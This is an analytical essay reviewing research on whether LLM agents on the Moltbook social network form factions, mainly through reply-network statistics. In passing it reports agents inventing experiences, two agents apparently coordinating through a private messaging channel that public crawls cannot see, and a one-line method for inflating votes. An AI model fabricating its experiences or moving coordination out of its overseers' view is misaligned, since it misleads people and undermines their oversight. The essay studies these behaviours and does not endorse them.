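*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a study of agents playing cooperative games, sets a lower bar. It defines factionalism as a tendency to organize into groups that share an identity. The interaction graph must split along identity lines, and agents must direct more positive contact toward agents with their own label. By this standard, two chess clubs with different names could count as factions even if they were friendly with each other. The researchers chose which identity labels their agents saw, whereas researchers studying Moltbook would have to infer an agent's identity from its name or posts.

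### Enough contact to connect the members

If one-way comments count, Moltbook's agents easily have enough contact for factions to exist. In Holtz's reply graph, agents had replied to an average of 11.7 others, and more than 97% of agents belonged to one connected network. But a single agent can connect all the others by commenting on a post by each of them, even if the others have never replied to one another.

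Mutual pairs are a stricter measure. Each pair gives two agents one partner each, so Holtz's 6,899 mutual pairs among 5,981 agents give an average of 2.3 mutual partners per agent (2 × 6,899 / 5,981). The same calculation gives much lower averages for three other crawls.

| Source | Agents | Mutual pairs | Mutual partners per agent | Inside share needed to detect two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
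| Holtz | 5,981 | 6,899 | 2.3 | 83% |
| Li and colleagues | 22,021 | about 13,500 | 1.2 | 95% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | about 120,850 | 18,855 | 0.31 | impossible |
| Zhang and colleagues | 27,269 | 3,083 | 0.23 | impossible |

If mutual pairs form at random in a large population, agents form a single connected network that contains a sizable share of the population only if they average more than one partner each. Suppose you start with any agent and visit its partners, then their partners, and so on. With an average of 0.31, you reach about 0.31 agents at the first step, 0.10 at the second and 0.03 at the third, so the search soon stops. Threads on Moltbook die out for the same reason. With an average above one, the search can keep going. At 2.3, the connected network would contain about 86% of all agents.

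#### The detectability limit

The last column of the table uses a limit that Decelle and colleagues derived in 2011. It applies to a large network with two equal groups, where agents link at random apart from a preference for their own group. If agents have *c* partners on average, no method can use the links to sort them into the two groups better than guessing unless they average over √*c* more partners inside their group than outside it. The limit is often written as 2√*c* because the original formula uses link rates that are twice the number of partners on each side.

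With 2.3 partners, the difference must exceed 1.5, which means about 1.9 partners inside the group and 0.4 outside. Researchers could therefore detect a strong split in Holtz's data but not a mild one. With 0.31 partners, the difference would have to exceed 0.56, which is impossible because it can't be larger than 0.31 even with every partner inside the group. Most agents would have no mutual partner, and the rest would form tiny fragments. Researchers couldn't tell from the links which fragments belonged to the same side.

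Missing comments may be a large part of why the averages are low, as they are for the low reciprocity figures. The site would need about 60,400 mutual pairs to average one partner per agent, which is 3.2 times the number Zerhoudi and colleagues found. Missing comments could account for a gap of that size, because in the other two crawls from early February, Li and colleagues' data contain more than four times as many mutual pairs as Zhang and colleagues'.

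The choice of which agents to count matters less. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 53,809 agents wrote at least five posts or comments. Even if both members of every mutual pair were in this group, its agents would average only 0.70 mutual partners each.

#### A core that the average hides

Both limits assume that agents are about equally active, which is far from true on Moltbook. Suppose 2,000 of the 120,850 agents have ten mutual partners each, all within those 2,000. They would account for 10,000 of the 18,855 mutual pairs, and the site's average would still be 0.31 mutual partners per agent. But with ten partners each, two equal groups within these 2,000 would be detectable if agents had about two-thirds of their partners in their own group. Two factions of 1,000 agents could therefore exist on a site where the average agent has almost no mutual contact.

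There is some evidence against such a core. Holtz found that highly connected agents mostly interacted with agents that had few connections, with a correlation of −0.21 between the number of connections at each end of a link. *Let There Be Claws* ranked agents both as "hubs", which comment on popular authors, and as "authorities", whose posts attract comments from hubs. No agent appears in the top 20 of both lists. The busiest commenters and the most popular authors were therefore mostly different agents, whereas members of a mutual core would tend to be both.

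Neither result rules out a core. The correlation covers all links, most of which are one-way, and could hide a few hundred agents that regularly answer one another. The data behind *Let There Be Claws* leave out nested replies, so popular authors look less responsive than they were. A direct test would remove all one-way links, then repeatedly remove agents with fewer than, say, five mutual partners until no such agents remain. Any agents left would form a core, and researchers could look for groups within it.

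### More contact inside than outside

Researchers usually look for groups with a program that divides the network in many ways and keeps the division with the highest modularity. Hou and Ji give the standard formula, where the sum runs over agents in the same group:

*Q* = (1 / 2*m*) Σ (*A*ᵢⱼ − *k*ᵢ*k*ⱼ / 2*m*)

*A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if agents *i* and *j* have a link and 0 otherwise, *k*ᵢ is the number of links agent *i* has, and *m* is the total number of links. *k*ᵢ*k*ⱼ / 2*m* is the expected number of links between the two agents if links were placed at random and each agent kept the same number of links. *Q* is the share of links inside groups minus the share expected by chance.

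For example, suppose A, B and C are all in contact with each other, D, E and F are too, and one link joins C to D. Six of the seven links (86%) are inside the two groups. We would expect 50% by chance, so the modularity is 0.86 − 0.50 = 0.36.

In Holtz's data, the best division had 14 groups and a modularity of 0.303. The groups averaged 427 agents, although the median agent had replied to only one other agent.

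#### Scores without groups

A modularity of 0.303 is weak evidence of groups, because the program picks the best of a vast number of divisions, and one can score well by luck. For example, a ring of 12 agents, each in contact only with its two neighbors, has no natural groups. But cutting it into three arcs of four agents puts nine of the 12 links inside arcs. By chance, a third of the links would fall there, so the modularity is 0.42. Random networks score above zero for the same reason.

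Hou and Ji compare Moltbook with randomly rewired networks in which each agent keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing links. Moltbook's modularity was substantially higher, so chance and uneven activity can't fully explain it. Its groups were also more similar in size than those in the random networks.

The groups that the program finds may still not be social groups. Researchers, including Hou and Ji, commonly ignore the direction of replies when they calculate modularity. As a result, if one agent comments on posts by 300 authors who get almost no comments from anyone else, the program will tend to put all 301 in one group, even though no two of the authors have interacted.

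Rewiring doesn't always expose such audiences. Suppose ten agents run in the morning and comment on 100 posts by different authors, and ten others run in the evening and comment on posts by 100 other authors. None of the authors ever comments. The network splits into two groups with a modularity of 0.5. Rewiring would mix the morning and evening agents and lower the score, so this site would also look more modular than expected by chance, although no agent has received an answer.

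Language can divide a site in the same way. Li and colleagues found that 88.8% of posts were in English, 4.2% in Simplified Chinese and 1.0% in French. If agents mostly answer posts in their own language, those who share a language will form a group even if they have nothing else in common.

#### How closed the groups are

*Let There Be Claws* found 56 groups in the comments from Moltbook's first 12 days, with 69.6% of links running between groups. If the groups were equal in size and links formed by chance, about 98% would run between groups, so agents do show a preference for their own group. But members of a faction deal mainly with one another, and members of most of these groups don't.

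The paper also reports each group's conductance, which for a small group is the share of its members' links that lead outside, with each internal link counted twice, once for each member it joins. The median was 0.77, so in at least half the groups, about three-quarters or more of the members' links led outside. The mean was only 0.63, which suggests that some groups were much more closed than the rest. Those groups would be the best places to look for a faction, but the paper doesn't identify them.

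The same paper also builds a network that links two agents if they have posted in the same submolt, whether or not they have ever replied to each other. After removing submolts with more than 100 members, the researchers found 99 groups among 804 agents, with a modularity of 0.90. These groups appear much stronger largely because of how the researchers built the network. If 14 agents each post once in the same small submolt, they become a fully connected group with 91 links, even if none of them read the others' posts.

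### Stable membership

Zhang and colleagues found that the median submolt on Moltbook lasted 1.8 hours and that 47.3% lasted an hour or less. However, the median gives an abandoned submolt the same weight as one with thousands of members. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' longer crawl, 36.4% of submolts contained exactly one post, while m/general held 63.4% of all posts. A faction in m/general could have lasted for weeks while thousands of other submolts were created and abandoned.

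Zhang and colleagues' data also cover only nine days, so a submolt that opened on the eighth day could be observed for two days at most. The 1.8-hour figure is good evidence that agents abandoned most of the communities they created, but it doesn't measure how long agents stayed in contact with one another.

The finding that 72.5% of agents posted in only one submolt is a poor measure of loyalty, because it includes agents who posted only once and so couldn't have posted anywhere else. In *Let There Be Claws*, 88.3% of authors posted in one submolt, but 67.6% had only one post. Among those who posted more than once, about 64% kept to one submolt. Many of these probably posted only in m/general, the default, which is far too large and mixed to be a faction.

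#### Comparing groups week by week

No study of Moltbook appears to have tracked group membership from week to week. Researchers could do this by finding the groups in each week's replies and matching each group with the most similar one a week later. If 12 members of a 20-agent group were in a 20-agent group the next week, the two groups would contain 28 different agents, and the overlap would be 12/28, or 43%.

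The 43% overlap would need to be compared with two other figures. The first is the overlap between two runs of the group-finding program on the same data, because such programs often give different answers each time, and 43% might be as high as the program allows. The second is the overlap among only the agents active in both weeks, because agents that stop writing reduce the overlap even if the remaining members stay together.

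The nearest existing evidence concerns changes in how communities use words. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) measured whether these changes follow a consistent course over several weeks. The average autocorrelation, which is higher when successive changes resemble each other, was 0.167 on Moltbook, 0.313 on mature Reddit forums and 0.622 on PTT, a long-running Taiwanese bulletin board.

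Age doesn't fully explain the difference. r/vibecoding, a young subreddit, scored only 0.082, but randomly shuffling its weeks almost never produced a score as high. On Moltbook, shuffled weeks often scored just as high as the real sequence (*p* = 0.41). This is consistent with Moltbook having no lasting communities with habits of their own. But the measure covers the whole site, so a stable circle of 20 agents would barely affect it.

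*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that the average content of Moltbook's posts soon stabilized while individual posts remained varied, and concluded that the site did not collapse into an echo chamber. These findings are not evidence against factions, because two hostile camps of constant size would also produce a stable average and a wide spread of opinions.

### Opposition to others

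Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 0.01% of the relations between messages were conflicts, which seems to settle the question of opposition. The sets of relations they describe for the top two levels of threads contain about 639,000 cases, so 0.01% would be about 64 conflicts.

A number this low reflects the classifier more than the agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues used an existing model trained on human arguments, and they report no check against hand-labeled Moltbook comments. If an agent praises a post and then explains why its main claim is wrong, the classifier could easily label the comment as support. At the top level, it also examined only the first comment on each post, although disputes may take longer to develop.

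Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the figure of roughly 64 conflicts above is much too low. They found that 7.5% of responses to posts containing scams, manipulation or other attacks were warnings or reports. At that rate, about 220 of the 2,966 comments on one anti-human manifesto would be warnings or reports, more than three times that figure.

But their own measure overstates conflict. A keyword search found 74,138 mentions of conflict among 483,065 posts and comments, or about one in every seven. Words associated with conflict also occur in advice about security attacks and in discussions of conflicting versions of a program. Copied text adds to the count too. If the most duplicated comment contained one of the keywords, its 10,637 copies would make up 14% of the total.

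Researchers could estimate the conflict rate better by having people read a few thousand randomly chosen exchanges and mark the disagreements, including polite ones. They could then check whether agents in the same reply group tended to disagree with the same outsiders. Without this check, even an accurate conflict rate would be little evidence for or against factions, because agents can quarrel individually without forming sides.

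Tone is a poor measure of opposition. Li and colleagues' emotion classifier detected anger in 1.59% of posts and disgust in 0.33%, but an agent can oppose a rival in neutral language. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) similarly notes that neutral replies on Moltbook may be helpful, evasive or bland.

#### Downvotes

Downvotes are a more direct sign of opposition, and agents rarely used them. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 19,340 downvotes on posts, compared with 3.16 million upvotes. About 0.9% of posts received any downvotes, and those posts averaged fewer than two each. Large-scale organized downvoting is therefore unlikely, although a few posts could have received many of the downvotes.

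The shortage of downvotes doesn't show that agents agreed. Agents on a scheduled visit mostly work through a checklist, and voting wasn't on it until March. Also, 97.3% of comments received no upvotes, so agents rarely voted on comments in either direction.

#### Whether agents move apart

Simulations suggest that language models don't readily form opposing camps by themselves. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) tested five models by placing an agent with strong opinions next to a hostile neighbor. With every model, the agent either moved toward the neighbor's opinion or stayed where it was.

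The researchers also simulated two communities that began with opposing opinions. With default agents, the gap between the communities' opinions shrank to between 38% and 55% of its original size. When agents had a confirmation bias, favoring views like their own, the gap barely shrank.

Moltbook's agents, however, are not default agents, because their owners give them personality files. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, an agent told to be contrarian disagreed more than the others. The simulations therefore suggest that spontaneous factions are less likely, but they provide little evidence about factions that owners set up. An owner could create lasting opposition by telling twenty agents to defend one cause and criticize its opponents.

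### Groups that observers have described

Several reports on Moltbook describe communities, religions or movements. Li and colleagues write that agents organize themselves into enclaves. They found that 73% of posts in m/philosophy were about consciousness and identity and that 66% of those in m/crypto were about economic activity.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found the opposite. Among submolts with enough posts, they classed 92.5% as topical melting pots and only 1.4% as focused. In m/crypto, 23% of posts were about cryptocurrency. The studies used different topic categories and periods, which may explain much of the disagreement. Neither result is direct evidence about factions, because agents can share a topic without ever answering one another, and opposing factions would probably write about the same topic.

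Zhang and colleagues report "tribal identities", governance and religion, but they too rely on keywords. Tribal language was most common in the first two days, when many agents were introducing themselves. And a post about governance doesn't show that anyone governed. Zhang and colleagues partly accept this, since they describe the site's social life as an illusion.

#### Religions and their critics

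Crustafarianism has more of the features of a group. Scott Alexander wrote in *Moltbook*, an Astral Codex Ten essay from when Moltbook was four days old, that Crustafarianism's first 64 members became "prophets" who could write scripture. Zhang and colleagues counted 153 posts and 51 subscribers in its submolt. The list of prophets would make a good test because it names the members in advance. Researchers could check how many of the 2,016 possible pairs of prophets had replied to each other, and how many did so again in March, but nobody appears to have done this.

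Opposition is harder to find. The religion's founder approached a rival faith called Emergence and suggested both might be versions of the same philosophy. Emergence grew partly through an agent that posted invitations under hundreds of other agents' posts. In a reply graph, these invitations would produce a star around one agent rather than a community of believers.

Alexander also describes agents that dismissed religion and philosophy as distractions from useful work. This is the clearest division of opinion in his essay, but two of his three examples are poor evidence of a faction. Coalition_node_039 has a name that fits the family of 141 numbered accounts that Zhang and colleagues flagged as possibly under common control. According to *Let There Be Claws*, Senator_Tommy received comments from 288 agents but commented on posts by only 12, so the commenters look more like an audience than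 a group of allies.

#### A planned strike

One group planned joint action against outsiders. An agent called ClaudeAlliance proposed that agents switch to open-source models for 24 hours on 1 March to protest against the companies supplying their language models. When Alexander wrote his essay, two other agents had offered to join.

Three agents with a shared opponent and a strike date come closer to the definition than any of the religions. But offering to join takes one comment, and Alexander doubted that agents could organize something a month ahead. Posts on Moltbook don't reliably show which model wrote them, so a crawl probably couldn't confirm whether the strike took place. Posts fell by almost half around 1 March, but three strikers among thousands of agents would have made no visible difference, and the drop coincided with a new checklist in which Moltbook told agents to post less.

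#### The Nano accounts

The best candidate for a faction in the published networks may be a group of 14 accounts promoting Nano, a cryptocurrency also known as XNO. *Let There Be Claws* found that almost all of them had posted in the same submolts. They share a cause, and several have names such as XNO_Scout and XNO_Advocate_Bot, so they would meet the common-identity requirement in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*.

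But the only contact the paper measures among the 14 accounts is posting in the same place. It doesn't report whether they answered one another, stayed together or criticized supporters of other currencies. The matching names could also mean that one person ran several of the accounts. Someone could answer all of these questions except ownership from public posts, and could read every exchange because the 14 accounts form only 91 pairs.

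### Factions without public replies

The strongest argument for factions is that they may not show up in public replies. Agents would need few public replies if they supported one another with votes, followed the same leaders, talked privately or took orders from a common owner. A successful secret faction might avoid public replies altogether.

Researchers can't test most of these possibilities with public data. Moltbook's API gives vote totals but not the voters' names, as *Let There Be Claws* notes. It also gives each agent's follower count but not the full network of who follows whom, according to Holtz.

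Vote totals are unreliable evidence of a following. In the first days, an agent called Shellraiser declared itself king and received 316,416 upvotes, about 18 times the number of agents in Hou and Ji's data from the same period. Alexander concluded that its owner had found a way to create votes. Zhang and colleagues describe a post that explained one way to do this, by sending 50 vote requests at once.

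#### Eudaemon_0 and AI-Noon

The best-known report of private contact concerns Eudaemon_0 and AI-Noon. AI-Noon's owner used it for reminders of Islamic prayer times, and on Moltbook it wrote in the style of a Muslim jurist. Eudaemon_0 adopted one of AI-Noon's themes, the distinction between *ikhlas* (sincerity) and *riya* (showing off), and brought it up constantly. It said it had learned more about *ikhlas* in a "private conversation" with AI-Noon.

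Alexander suspects that AI-Noon and Eudaemon_0 used a messaging app built by Eudaemon_0's owner, and that the app kept AI-Noon's messages in Eudaemon_0's prompt. If so, one agent had a lasting influence on another through a channel that no crawl of Moltbook would record. This would support the argument that an analysis of public replies can miss important relationships.

But the evidence is thin. The only source for the private conversation is Eudaemon_0, and agents on Moltbook sometimes invent their experiences. Alexander cites one that claimed to have spent weeks debating software design. His explanation of the app is also a guess. Eudaemon_0 could have picked up the theme from AI-Noon's public posts and kept it in a note file.

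Even if the story is true, the two agents were not a faction. The essay describes no other member and no common opponent. Eudaemon_0 also did not deal mainly with AI-Noon in public. *Let There Be Claws* found that Eudaemon_0 had commented on posts by 401 agents and received comments from 423. But the case suggests how a faction could form. If an app put messages from the same ten agents into one another's prompts every day, they could stay coordinated without replying to each other in public.

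#### Small circles in a large site

A faction could also use public replies and still not be visible in the averages. Ten circles of 20 agents, in which every member had exchanged replies with all the others in its circle, would contain 1,900 mutual pairs. If Zerhoudi and colleagues' data had contained no such circles, adding these ten would raise the number of mutual partners per agent only from 0.31 to 0.34.

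The detectability limit applies to large groups whose members each know only a few others, not to such circles. Twenty agents that all answer one another would stand out in almost any network, so researchers could search for them directly, then check whether the same agents were still in contact a few weeks later. The site-wide figures are therefore better evidence against large factions than against small ones.

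#### Agents or their owners

If researchers found a closed, lasting and hostile group, they would still have to work out whether the agents or their operators had formed it. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that agents with little autonomy may form a society of their operators rather than of agents. On this view, 20 accounts that attack a rival because their owner told them to are one person's campaign, whereas 20 agents with different owners would be a faction of agents if they came to oppose the same rival through their own exchanges.

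Lee and colleagues write that Moltbook's public traces make it hard to tell how far agents decide for themselves and how far their users direct them. The posts also don't show whether agents have stable goals of their own, which matters because opposition implies a conflict between goals. An agent may attack a rival today because of a line in its personality file and stop tomorrow when its owner edits that line.

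Alexander looked for the instructions owners had given their agents and found only four people or agents willing to discuss them. Most of the instructions amounted to "go viral" or "be crazy". Four volunteers can't represent tens of thousands of agents, and an owner running a covert campaign would be especially unlikely to come forward. Telling the two kinds of group apart would require a larger sample of personality files and session records, most of which are on the owners' machines.
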